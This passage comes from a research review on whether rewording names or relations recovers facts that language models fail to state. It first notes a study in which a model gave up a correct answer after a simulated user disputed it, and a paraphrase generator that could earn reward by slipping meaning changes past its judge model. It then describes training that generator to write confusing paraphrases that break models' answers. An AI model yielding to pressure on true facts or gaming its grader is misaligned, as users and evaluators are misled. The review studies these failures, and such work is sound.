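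Saynova and colleagues disrupted the model's internal activity and restored it piece by piece to find which parts mattered. Exact recall depended on the middle layers, while guesses based on cues depended more on late layers at the last word of the prompt. In principle, this difference could help separate real recoveries from lucky ones.

A simpler check uses invented names that contain the same clue. Drug names work well for this because their endings indicate the type of drug. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) made up names such as "dimicillin", which has the ending of a real antibiotic, and compared them with nonsense names such as "dimiglimto". Ten models had to choose a definition for each name, with "non-existent drug" among the options. They chose the definition matching the drug ending more often for names like "dimicillin" than for the nonsense names, and larger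 models did this more than small ones. Some models treated "tablecillin" as a medicine.

Mo and colleagues then measured how far the same shortcut explains answers about real drugs. They replaced the beginning of each name, the ending or both, and recorded how much the probability of the right definition fell. If $p$ is that probability for the real name, $p_{\text{end}}$ the probability when only the ending is real, and $p_0$ the probability when neither part is, the share of the answer that comes from the ending alone is

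$$\frac{p_{\text{end}} - p_0}{p - p_0}$$

averaged over ten invented replacements. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the ending was the main source of the answer for 206 of 653 real drugs, while the full name was the main source for 157. The model gave the right definition the highest probability about 93 percent of the time in both groups, so accuracy alone couldn't distinguish knowledge of the drug from knowledge of the ending.

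The same idea would work for RedirectQA. A researcher could invent nicknames in the style of "Pepillo II" and count how often the model answers "soccer". If it does so most of the time, the recovery for José García Castro is weak evidence that the model knows his sport, but the evidence is much stronger if the model usually names another sport for the invented nicknames.

How much a name helps also depends on the relation. A name can narrow down a sport, an occupation or a country, which have few likely values, but it is much less helpful for identifying someone's father or exact town of birth. Even nationality can be hard to infer from a name, since "-ovich" is typical of several Slavic countries and "Lee" is common in Korea, China, Vietnam and the English-speaking world (*Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, 2026).

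Newer models still do this. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person for 14 to 20 percent of invented names, so just asking a model whether it knows a name is a poor safeguard. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) uses a stricter test, which counts an entity as recognised only if the model's answer contains a true, specific fact that nobody could guess from the name or the context. Applying that test to recovered facts would probably lower the total, but the remaining recoveries would be more convincing.

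### Did the model answer about someone else?

Ambiguous names mainly distort the count of losses. David Guetta has released music as Jack Back, which is one letter away from the name of the actor Jack Black, so Pythia 12B's answer of "actor" may have been correct for Black. Warren Buffett's father was also named Howard Buffett, so the wrong answer about Howard G. Buffett's father could have come from confusing Howard G. with his grandfather.

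RedirectQA's filters remove names that exactly match another entity's label, but they don't catch near matches. The dataset also has 977 entries with a surname alone and 395 with a given name alone. Wikipedia's editors may consider one person the obvious meaning of such a name, but a model trained on a wider range of text may associate it with other people too. Some of the 31.4 percent loss for aliases and abbreviations is therefore probably due to misidentifying the entity rather than failing to recall a fact about the right one.

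Both kinds of error are a concern when using names to recover facts. The known-entity features described in the last section could make a model more willing to answer under a famous alias, even when the alias makes the model answer about another person. LMCRAWL did not check its names, so it was more exposed to this problem than RedirectQA.

### Names in other languages

The strongest evidence that names might not matter much comes from *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (Semenov and Sennrich, 2025). It studies a popular set of factual questions whose creators translated the sentence templates and the names separately and then combined them. The resulting sentences were often ungrammatical. For example, the Russian sentence about where the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya was born had a masculine verb. The Czech template for a country's capital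 used the word for financial capital.

Semenov and Sennrich used Google Translate to translate whole sentences instead. They measured how often Llama 2 7B ranked the right object above up to 50 wrong ones. The share rose from 57.9 to 67.0 percent in Czech and from 54.7 to 78.6 percent in Indonesian, but hardly changed in Spanish and Croatian. Google Translate often chose different names as well, but they found no significant effect of the names. The old Russian sentences put the surname first, as on an official form ("Tolstoi, Lev Nikolaevich"). Natural name order came with gains of only 1 to 6 percentage points, depending on the relation. Keeping the English titles of books and films seemed to help in Czech and Croatian but to hurt in Ukrainian.

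Fluency mattered more, and so did short clarifications that Google Translate sometimes added, such as stating that a title belonged to a film. These clarifications reduce ambiguity without changing the name. For example, "Who directed the film *The Pianist*?" is clearer than "Who directed *The Pianist*?", and the word "film" doesn't give away the director. But "the DJ Jack Back" would give away the answer to a question about Jack Back's occupation.

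This contradicts RedirectQA less than it first appears to. Reordering the parts of Tolstoy's name is a small change, closer to a spelling variant than to a pseudonym. The study also changed the names together with the grammar and the clarifications, so its results don't isolate the effect of the names. It tested only one fairly old model, and choosing among 51 candidates is easier than producing an answer without a list. Names still seem to have mattered in Chinese, where most of the small improvement came from keeping a name in Latin letters or giving it in both scripts.

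Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, changed only the subject's name. They asked 12 models about 2,619 facts in 17 languages, then put the subject's English name into the non-English questions. For example, a Japanese question about the capital of フランス would contain "France". The rest of the question and the expected answer stayed in the original language.

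| Model | Original name (%) | English name instead (%) | Both names (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 43 | 54 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71 | 75 | 76 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73 | 75 | 76 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 51 | 56 | 58 |

Average accuracy rose in all 12 models, and it rose most in the larger OLMo models, whose training text is mainly English. These gains are net of any answers that the change made worse. An English word hardly makes a Japanese sentence more fluent, so the name can make a difference even when the grammar gets no better.

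In every model, giving both names worked better than replacing one with the other. LMCRAWL instead used each name in a separate query. A recovery method that asked about "George Clanton (Mirror Kisses)" would need one call instead of two and would have no conflicting answers to choose between. Using both names might also reduce ambiguity, since few other people share both. But the query would still contain any clue in the second name, and Liu and colleagues tested only pairs of names from different languages.

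## How much depends on the wording of the relation?

To isolate the effect of the relation's wording, researchers keep the subject's name fixed and change only the words that link it to the object. Most have measured how often a model's answer changes, or looked for wordings that make a right answer wrong. Far fewer have measured how often rewording corrects a wrong answer, which is what matters for recovering facts.

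### How often do different wordings agree?

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) built the standard early test, ParaRel, for *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. It has 328 fill-in-the-blank wordings for 38 relations, about nine per relation. They started with Petroni and colleagues' templates, added the correct ones from Jiang and colleagues' larger collection, and drew others from Wikipedia sentences and their own knowledge of English. The models had to choose from a list of the objects that occur with each relation, which makes the task easier.

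For a subject $s$ and a relation with $n$ wordings, consistency is the share of pairs of wordings that produce the same object:

$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{k<l} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_k(s) = \hat{y}_l(s)\right]$$

Here $\hat{y}_k(s)$ is the model's answer under wording $k$, and the bracket counts 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. The larger BERT had the highest average, at 61.1 percent. A model would get this score on nine wordings if it gave one answer to seven of them and a different answer to the other two. Its score varied widely between relations, from 92 percent for capitals to 44 percent for owners.

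BERT gave the right object for 48.1 percent of the facts under the original handwritten wording, for 65.7 percent under at least one wording, and for 29.5 percent under every wording. Accepting a right answer under any wording could therefore add 17.6 percentage points to the original score, about as much as the 18.6 points that requiring a right answer under every wording would remove. Some of the added answers must be lucky guesses.

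Agreement between wordings was only a rough sign that an answer was right. Pairs of wordings agreed 65.2 percent of the time for facts that BERT predicted correctly under at least one wording, and 48.1 percent of the time for facts it never predicted correctly. BERT predicted that Microsoft had developed Yahoo! Messenger under all three of the wordings that Elazar and colleagues print, even though the name contains the answer. A rule like LMCRAWL's, which accepts an object if two wordings produce it, would accept this wrong answer.

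Small changes in wording altered some answers. Two wordings got the same answer 78.7 percent of the time when they shared their main words and grammatical structure and differed only in details such as tense or word order. When the structure also differed, the figure was 67.5 percent.

Elazar and colleagues then trained the smaller BERT to give similar probabilities under different wordings of three relations. On 25 other relations, its consistency rose from 58.2 to 64.0 percent and its accuracy from 45.6 to 47.4 percent. When they left out the usual training on predicting hidden words, consistency reached 80.8 percent but accuracy fell to 16.9 percent.

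### Sentence structure and worked examples

Rewording a sentence often adds information and changes its form. In *Dissecting Paraphrases*, Linzbach, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024) separated these two changes using 34 million prompts built from one pattern. They kept the words for the relation fixed and added the type of the subject or the object, either in a separate clause ("Paris is a city and is the capital of ___") or as a noun phrase beside the name ("The city Paris is the capital of ___").

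BERT got 27.9 percent of the Wikidata facts right with the plain sentence. Adding the object's type in a clause, as in "Paris is the capital of ___, which is a country", raised this to 36.5 percent. Adding the same kind of information as a noun phrase lowered it to 26.3 percent. For the subject's type, the form made little difference (33.6 against 32.1 percent).

The gains are probably overestimates, because Linzbach and colleagues chose the type that made the right answer most probable, which requires knowing the answer. The most helpful clause also comes after the blank, where a model that writes from left to right can't use it. But a reworded question for a current model could still put the type first, as in "Which country is Paris the capital of?"

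The wording matters less when the prompt includes worked examples. In *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, Zhao and colleagues tested about 100 templates for each of 41 relations. Without examples, Llama 3 8B got 34 percent of the facts right on average, 71 percent with the best template for each relation, and 88 percent if a correct answer to any prompt counted. With four examples in the same template as the question, the three figures were 73, 77 and 86 percent. Choosing among names for the subject also raised the last two figures in each set, so they don't measure the effect of the relation's wording alone.

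The examples hardly changed how many facts at least one prompt could recover, but they made an ordinary prompt far more likely to recover them. Some of the improvement may come from showing the model what kind of answer to give. When LMCRAWL asked for objects, its prompts contained worked examples in one fixed format, so rewording the relation probably recovered fewer additional facts than it would have without examples. Even so, the best single template for the relation missed the facts that account for the 9-point difference between 77 and 86 percent.

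### When a paraphrase asks something else

Some wordings produce different answers because they mean different things. BERT correctly completed "was born in" with Amsterdam for the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw, but it completed "is native to" with Madagascar. Writers use "native to" mostly for plants and animals, and Madagascar is famous for both, so BERT may have chosen a word that fits sentences about wildlife. Elazar and colleagues knew that their wordings were looser than strict paraphrases. Wordings collected by a program can be much worse. Zhao and colleagues found "to meet" among Jiang and colleagues' prompts for the place where someone works, presumably from sentences about people who travelled to a city to meet someone.

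LMCRAWL could make this kind of error because its three paraphrasing instructions give the model the relation without the subject. That may be why its paraphrase of "notable work" could apply to a charity or a bridge as well as a novel. Other relations are also ambiguous without the subject. Cohen and colleagues list "follows" as a relation for the year 1585, meaning that 1585 comes after 1584. A model given only "follows" could just as well describe it as supporting a team.

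The two safeguards, allowing the model to answer "Don't know" and requiring two wordings to agree, work better against nonsense than against a clear question about something else. A meaningless query usually gets "Don't know", but if "place of birth" became "the city where a person lived", the model could confidently answer "Manchester" for Turing, who lived there but wasn't born there. Requiring agreement helps only if the two wordings don't change the meaning in the same way, and here one model wrote all the paraphrases from similar instructions.

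Researchers who study paraphrases usually check them more directly. For ParaRel, two further experts reviewed every wording, and graduate students then judged a sample with real subjects and objects filled in. The students accepted 95.5 percent of the intended paraphrases and rejected 98.3 percent of the control pairs, whose wordings expressed different relations.

Faghih and colleagues automated the check. A language model first judged whether two questions asked for exactly the same information. A second model, trained to recognise when one sentence follows from another, then tested whether each question implied the other, and only pairs that passed both steps were kept. Checking both directions matters because a rewording can lose a detail. Being born in London implies being born in England, but not the reverse. When people reviewed about 1,250 of the remaining pairs, agreement was between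 92 and 98 percent, depending on the dataset.

A crawler could more easily check each new wording by trying it on people whose details are already known and differ, such as Turing, who was born in London, worked in Manchester and died in Wilmslow. If a new wording of "place of birth" keeps returning workplaces for people like him, the crawler should drop it.

### Searching for wordings that break an answer

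The largest recent failure rates come from paraphrases designed to cause failures. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to reword factual questions, without changing their meaning, so that another model's answers went from right to wrong. The small model's prompt suggests double negatives, nested clauses, archaic language and other "confusing stylistic patterns".

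They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several outputs and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. In the first stage, the generator earned rewards for paraphrases that kept the meaning and differed from one another. In the second stage, a model called Qwen2.5 3B answered each paraphrase, using about 7,000 questions that it had answered correctly in their original form. The reward was then

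$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + D + F & \text{if the meaning is the same and the answer is no longer right} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$D$ runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for paraphrases that differ more from the others in the group. $F$ is 2 for a wrong answer and 1 for an answer that only partly matches, such as a broader category.

Yu and colleagues then tested other models on three sets of questions. SimpleQuestions and PopQA contain questions about single facts, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite popular misconceptions. For each model, they kept the questions it had answered correctly and counted how many it got wrong under one paraphrase, and how many under at least one of five. They did not count a wrong answer as a failure if the language model DeepSeek-V3 classified the paraphrase as changing the question's meaning. Each cell in the table gives the failure rate for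 one paraphrase, then the rate for at least one of five, both in percent. All the paraphrases come from their larger generator, which has 3 billion parameters.

| Model answering | SimpleQuestions | PopQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40 / 87 | 38 / 82 | 48 / 87 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37 / 74 | 37 / 82 | 46 / 86 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 35 / 71 | 38 / 82 | 48 / 87 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40 / 51 | 46 / 61 | 42 / 54 |
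| GPT-5 | 10 / 26 | 8 / 18 | 6 / 15 |

GPT-5 was much steadier than the others, but size alone didn't help much, since Qwen2.5 32B did little better than the 3B model. DeepSeek-V3's failures on SimpleQuestions fell largely on the same questions. Its failure rate was 40 percent for one paraphrase, and 51 percent of questions failed under at least one of five. If the failures had been independent, the second figure would have been about 92 percent.

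The special training mattered less than the instruction to be confusing. On TruthfulQA, DeepSeek-V3 wrote paraphrases from the same prompt without special training, and for 51 percent of the questions Qwen2.5 7B had answered correctly, at least one paraphrase led it to a wrong answer. The small generator's rate was 30 percent before training and 46 percent after.

Sentence length and complexity alone don't explain the failures either. Paraphrases that made a correct answer wrong had very similar distributions of length and grammatical depth to those that kept it correct. In one example where the right answer was "Greek", Qwen2.5 3B answered "English" to one paraphrase and "film" to another. "Film" is the wrong kind of answer, which suggests that the model sometimes misinterpreted the question rather than failing to recall the fact.

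### Did the meaning really stay the same?

DeepSeek-V3 judged whether paraphrases kept the question's meaning during both training and testing, so the generator could have learned to earn its reward easily by making changes in meaning that DeepSeek-V3 failed to detect. Yu and colleagues therefore had two other language models judge the TruthfulQA paraphrases, and asked graduate students to judge those for 100 of the questions. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87 percent of single paraphrases, the other two models 84 and 86 percent, and the students 83 percent.

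These figures are close, but they are overall acceptance rates, so they don't show whether the judges accepted the same paraphrases. They also don't show whether people would accept the paraphrases that led the model to a wrong answer, which are the most likely to have changed the question's meaning.

Bad paraphrases make little difference to the result for Qwen2.5 7B, because a few in every hundred can't explain a failure rate of 46 percent. They could matter much more for GPT-5, whose rate on TruthfulQA was 6 percent. If the students' acceptance rate held for the whole set, at least 4 paraphrases in every hundred would have passed DeepSeek-V3's check but not theirs. In the worst case, those would account for most of GPT-5's failures under a single paraphrase. But the students checked only 100 questions, so the true gap between their acceptance rate and DeepSeek-V3's could also be close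 to zero.

### Why losses say little about recovery

The table leaves out every question that the model first got wrong, so its accuracy on the remaining questions could only fall. If a model gets a share $a$ of the original questions right, loses a share $l$ of those under a paraphrase and gains a share $g$ of the rest, its new accuracy is

$$a(1-l) + (1-a)g$$

Qwen2.5 7B got 14.6 percent of PopQA right at first and then lost 37.3 percent of those answers, or about five questions in every hundred. If the paraphrases had also corrected 6.4 percent of its wrong answers, its overall accuracy wouldn't have changed. GPT-5 started at 69.5 percent and lost 8.3 percent of its right answers, so the paraphrases would have had to correct 19 percent of its wrong ones to make up for the loss. Yu and colleagues don't report how many wrong answers the paraphrases corrected.

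Some of the lost answers were lucky guesses. A model that guesses a common occupation for an obscure person will sometimes be right, and a new wording may prompt a different guess. A test that starts from correct answers includes these guesses along with the facts the model knows.

The worst-of-five rate is also nearly the opposite of what a recovery method needs, which is how often at least one paraphrase produces the right answer. If four paraphrases produce the right answer and one doesn't, the question counts as a failure, even though any of the four would recover the fact. Even with a failure rate of 87 percent, every one of those facts could still be recoverable with some other wording.

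Ordinary paraphrases reduce accuracy far less. Across the 13 models that Faghih and colleagues tested, average accuracy over all phrasings stayed within 4 percentage points of accuracy on the original questions in both factual datasets. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found larger drops, of 6 to 10 points, for two 7-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice science questions, but also found that some paraphrases turned wrong answers into right ones.

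### Starting from wrong answers

Faghih and colleagues come closest to measuring the gain from rephrasing. They recovered correct answers to 7.2 percent of the SimpleQA questions that GPT-4.1 had not answered correctly as originally worded.

Yu and colleagues provide a less direct measure in a second experiment, which kept all the questions, including those the model had got wrong. They gave Qwen3 8B up to eight paraphrases of each question and discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning.

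| Questions and source of paraphrases | Average paraphrase right (%) | All right (%) | At least one right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, trained generator | 14.3 | 3.8 | 24.3 |
| PopQA, Qwen3 8B | 17.1 | 9.2 | 24.5 |
| SimpleQuestions, trained generator | 21.2 | 6.1 | 38.3 |
| SimpleQuestions, Qwen3 8B | 24.5 | 10.8 | 40.8 |

Trying every paraphrase would therefore yield correct answers to 40 to 80 percent more questions than relying on one. This is an upper limit, because picking out the correct answers requires an answer key. The table doesn't include accuracy on the original wording, so we can't tell how many of these questions the model first got wrong.

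Qwen3 8B's paraphrases tend to be near-copies of the question, but they recovered the answers to slightly more questions than the confusing paraphrases did, and each was more likely to produce a right answer. Plain rewordings look like the better choice for recovering facts.

Training a model to withstand paraphrases also leaves fewer facts to recover by rephrasing. After Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on their paraphrases with the correct answers, the share of SimpleQuestions it got right under every paraphrase from the trained generator rose from 6.1 to 16.9 percent, while the share it got right under at least one fell from 38.3 to 35.4 percent. The model became more reliable on questions it could already sometimes answer.

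*Not One Belief* (2026) examined 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5 7B got wrong on both the first and second turns. Asking the original question again in a new conversation corrected none of the answers. If the model used greedy decoding, this was inevitable, because the same input always gives the same output. Rewording the questions would have changed the input, but the experiment did not try that on these questions.

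None of these experiments starts with questions that a model declined to answer, so they don't measure how often rewording the relation recovers a withheld fact.

### When a user has talked the model out of its answer

A model can also lose a right answer during a conversation. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, first checked that a model answered a question correctly in two wordings. They then had a simulated user dispute the answer until the model accepted a particular false one. They continued the conversation from that point in several separate ways, including one that used a third wording the model had not seen.

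In their main experiment, the third wording came after five unrelated exchanges, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of the delay. They therefore ran a smaller test that varied wording and delay independently, using 47 cases in which Llama 3.2 3B had changed its answer in response to ordinary disagreement.

| When they asked again | Original wording right | New wording right |
|---|---|---|
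| Immediately | 24 of 47 | 29 of 47 |
| After five unrelated exchanges | 33 of 47 | 37 of 47 |

The new wording did slightly better both times, but the differences could easily be chance ($p$ = 0.68 and 0.50). Waiting seems to have helped more, and starting a new conversation gave 39 right answers.

In a separate set of 115 cases from three models, Dutta and colleagues compared the wordings in new conversations, and a program judged the answers. The original wording produced 108 right answers and the new one 101. The original had an advantage because they included a question only if the model had already answered that wording correctly. Together, these results give little reason to think rewording is the best remedy once a conversation contains a false answer, since removing the conversation works better.

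Wording can matter a great deal, though, when a prompt contains a false statement. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. They phrased the request as a plain question, as an unfinished sentence, or with an opening such as "Of course, the capital of Poland is". For Qwen3 14B, switching between the plain question and the "Of course" version changed how often it gave the memorised answer by 95 percentage points. The experiment tests whether a model relies on its memory or on the prompt, so this figure is weak evidence about ordinary recall. "Of course" can also signal that the writer is repeating what the prompt has just stated, so adding it does more than reword the relation.

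## When a model fails to state a fact, is the fact absent or out of reach?

Rephrasing a query can recover a fact only if the model has encoded it, so the usefulness of rephrasing depends on how many failures involve encoded facts. Researchers have tried to count these failures, but the count depends on what they accept as evidence that a model has encoded a fact.

### What could count as knowing

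Cohen and colleagues, who count any true statement by a model as knowledge, call their view of belief "dispositional". In philosophy, a disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under suitable conditions. Sugar, for example, is soluble even when dry. It is hard to decide which conditions are suitable for testing a model. Suppose we ask for Turing's birthplace in four ways. The model answers "London" once, "Manchester" once and "Don't know" twice, but its internal activity points to London as the best answer every time.

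| Definition of knowing | Verdict on this model |
|---|---|
| It states the fact in reply to one standard question | Depends on which of the four is the standard one |
| It states the fact under at least one phrasing | Knows |
| It states the fact under every phrasing | Does not know |
| It believes what it states, and true beliefs are knowledge | Knows that Turing was born in London, but also believes that he was born in Manchester |
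| Its internal activity ranks the fact above every wrong answer | Knows |

Accepting any phrasing suits someone who wants to collect everything a model can state, but it also counts lucky guesses. Someone who has to rely on the answers has reason to require every phrasing, though one badly worded question can then disqualify a fact. The dispositional view also counts guesses, since it credits a model that names London as the birthplace of every English person with a true belief about Turing's birthplace. This is why philosophers usually require more than true belief for knowledge. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) compared philosophers' definitions of knowledge with how researchers apply the word to language models, and found inconsistencies and gaps in the researchers' usage.

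### Facts that models encode but fail to recall

Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark called WikiProfile that sets a low bar for encoding a fact and a high one for knowing it. They collected eight answers to each question and had another model grade them. If $c_q$ of the answers to question $q$ are right and $i_q$ are wrong, the question's grade is

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

For each fact $f$, one set of questions, $E_f$, comes with the passage that the fact was taken from, and another set, $Q_f$, comes without it. The model encodes the fact if it passes any question in the first set, and knows it if it passes all the questions in the second:

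$$\text{encodes: } \exists\, q \in E_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad \text{knows: } \forall\, q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5$$

The benchmark has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One is that three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. To test encoding, Calderon and colleagues used the passage cut off just before Paterson's name and a version that ended with a question about the bassist. To test knowledge, they removed the passage, then asked for the bassist in two direct questions and gave the bassist and asked for the band in two reverse questions. One question of each kind stayed close to Wikipedia's wording, and the other sounded more natural ("the three guys from Friends Again").

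They tested 13 models with and without reasoning (text that a model writes before it answers). The table gives the percentage of facts in each group. It leaves out the few facts, usually under 1 percent, that a model did not encode but could answer with reasoning.

| Model | Neither encoded nor known | Encoded and known without reasoning | Encoded but known only with reasoning | Encoded but not known either way |
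|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma3 27B | 23.1 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma3 1B | 85.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded almost everything, but without reasoning they failed to recall 26 and 34 percent of the facts, respectively. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the encoded facts that they otherwise failed to recall. Larger models in the Gemma3 family improved mostly in encoding. From the smallest model to the largest, the share of facts that were encoded but not recalled even with reasoning rose from 13 to 32 percent.

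The strict definition of recall produces more of these apparently good candidates for rephrasing than someone asking a single question would find. A model counts as failing to recall the fact if it names Paterson under both direct wordings but can't name the band from the bassist. In the larger models, 40 to 50 percent of failures were on reverse questions only. In those cases, someone asking for the bassist would already have the right answer, so rewording the question would add nothing.

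The difficulty with reverse questions is an example of the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9 percent of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74 percent. But when Calderon and colleagues offered four possible answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and nine of the 13 models did better on them. They conclude that the models have the association in both directions and only fail to recall it. Multiple choice doesn't quite establish this, because a model may need only the direction it learned. If "Love and Money" is an option, the model can recall that band's bassist and confirm that the option fits. In the published example, it can also rule out "Friends Again", because the question already mentions that band.

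The gap between encoding and recall is wider for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 percent of facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5 percent from the most-visited fifth. Without reasoning, it could recall 63.3 percent of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6 percent of the popular ones. Reasoning added 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. Page visits only roughly indicate how often a fact appears in training text, but the result suggests another reason why LMCRAWL found so much less about obscure entities. Its model may have encoded some of the missing facts but failed to recall them.

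The encoding figures would be too high if models could guess the answers from the passages. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by selecting answers that were hard to guess and by testing encoding without reasoning. Gemma3 1B encoded only 14 percent of the facts, so only a small share of the answers can be obvious from the passages. A stronger model may still infer more from the same text.

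The figures also apply only to facts prominent enough to appear in Wikipedia. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) tested five open models, the largest with 120 billion parameters, on 791,060 facts from a collection of Arabic text about culturally obscure subjects. It asked about each fact eight times in each of two languages. For nearly all the facts, no model could give the answer. The questions came without the source passages, so the models may encode some of these facts but have trouble recalling them. But the results would be the same if the models had never learned most of them.

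### Does rewording matter if the average score stays the same?

Calderon and colleagues seriously challenge the idea that rephrasing recovers facts. They compared 13 models' scores on wordings close to Wikipedia's with their scores on natural wordings, with and without reasoning, for four kinds of question. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found no significant difference in any of the 104 tests and concluded that "phrasing is not a factor."

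This is good evidence that neither style of question works much better overall. It is not evidence that a second wording recovers no facts, because gains and losses can cancel out. Suppose a model answers questions about 1,000 facts in both styles:

| | Right under the natural wording | Wrong under the natural wording |
|---|---|---|
| Right under the close wording | 700 | 60 |
| Wrong under the close wording | 60 | 180 |

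Both wordings score 76 percent, so a test that compares the scores finds nothing. Yet 120 facts change between right and wrong, and someone who tried the natural wording after the close one had failed would recover 60 of the 240 missing facts. If $b$ of $n$ facts are right only under the first wording and $c$ only under the second, then

$$\text{difference in accuracy} = \frac{b - c}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{share of facts that flip} = \frac{b + c}{n}$$

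The difference can be zero however large $b$ and $c$ are, but recovery depends only on $c$. McNemar's test, a standard way to compare paired results, would also show no difference in this example, because it tests whether $b$ and $c$ are equal.

Faghih and colleagues found nearly this pattern with GPT-4.1. *Know2Guess* (2026), a benchmark for finding the limits of what models know, also compares prompts question by question, because the differences can disappear in overall rankings.

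The 104 tests may also have missed modest differences in the averages. For a model that gets about three quarters of 2,150 questions right, the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is about 1.3 percentage points. Calderon and colleagues used a strict correction, so a difference would have to reach roughly 5 points to count as significant. A test that paired the answers could detect smaller differences.

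The wordings were also unusually good, because the pipeline that built WikiProfile searched Google for other possible answers to each question and discarded a fact if any of its questions was ambiguous. Yu and colleagues instead searched for wordings that broke an answer. Both results can be true of the same model. Suppose each fact fails under 5 percent of wordings, and the failing wordings differ from fact to fact. Any two wordings would then both score 95 percent across the facts. But someone who tries 100 wordings of a single question has a 99 percent chance of finding one that fails, if the failures are independent.

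Calderon and colleagues could measure recovery with the answers they already have by counting the facts that failed under one direct wording and passed under the other. They would need to compare that count with the number of facts whose result changes between two batches of eight answers to the same wording, since a fact that the model gets right about half the time can pass in one batch and fail in the other by chance.

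### Right answers that a model never gives

Some facts seem to stay out of reach however often someone repeats the question. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for answers that a model can recognise internally but doesn't produce. They define knowledge by how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. For a question $q$, let $\Omega$ be all the pairs of a right answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde{a}$, and let $S$ be the score. The degree of knowledge is then the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

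$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a, \tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q, a) > S(q, \tilde{a})\right]$$

The score can come from the model's output, such as the probability that it generates an answer or that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. It can also come from a linear classifier, a simple program trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal activity. If the classifier ranks the answers better than any output score does, Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model has hidden knowledge.

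Gemma 2 9B was asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW also makes an engine called the B58.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | Near 0 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | Near 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | Near 0 | 0.465 |

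The model's most likely answer is BMW, so an ordinary probe would count the fact as unknown. In 1,000 random samples, the model produced "Volvo" but never "Volvo Buses", so someone who accepted any right answer would count the fact as known. The model's probabilities rank the right answer higher in three of the eight pairs, which gives a $K_q$ of 0.375, while the classifier gets all eight right. The example is slightly awkward because the question contains the word "Volvo", which gives both the model and the classifier a strong clue.

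Gekhman and colleagues repeated this with about 1,700 questions and three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, which are hard to guess. The classifier did better than every output score for all three models and all four relations, with an average relative advantage of 40 percent. The advantage was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama.

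For 56 percent of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right. Gekhman and colleagues then added the right answer to the candidates. In 9 percent of all questions, the classifier ranked it above every wrong answer, although the model had never generated it. When they also required the right answer to have a probability below 1 percent, the figure was 7.2 percent. Right answers that the model fails to generate limit how much sampling more answers can help. Using the classifier to choose among the 1,000 samples raised average accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 percent, but accuracy would have reached 32.0 percent if the right answer had always been among them.

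It's debatable whether this counts as knowing. A classifier can find information that the model never uses, and recognising a likely author is easier than naming one. A useful control would add a wrong answer of the same type that the model had also never generated, and count how often the classifier ranked it first. However, the classifier learned from pairs in which the right answer was the model's top choice and the wrong one was a random sample, so if anything it should favour answers that the model is likely to give, which would work against the finding.

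The study also doesn't rule out that rephrasing could recover some of these facts. The full definition averages $K_q$ over all paraphrases of a question, but Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording per fact because the experiment already required a lot of computation. After a thousand failures, the right answer probably has less than a 0.3 percent chance under that wording, but its chance under another wording is unknown. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right context might bring out some hidden knowledge without any access to the model's internal activity. These data can't confirm that, but asking the same models reworded versions of the questions in the 7.2 percent would test it directly.

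### Why does reasoning help with a simple fact?

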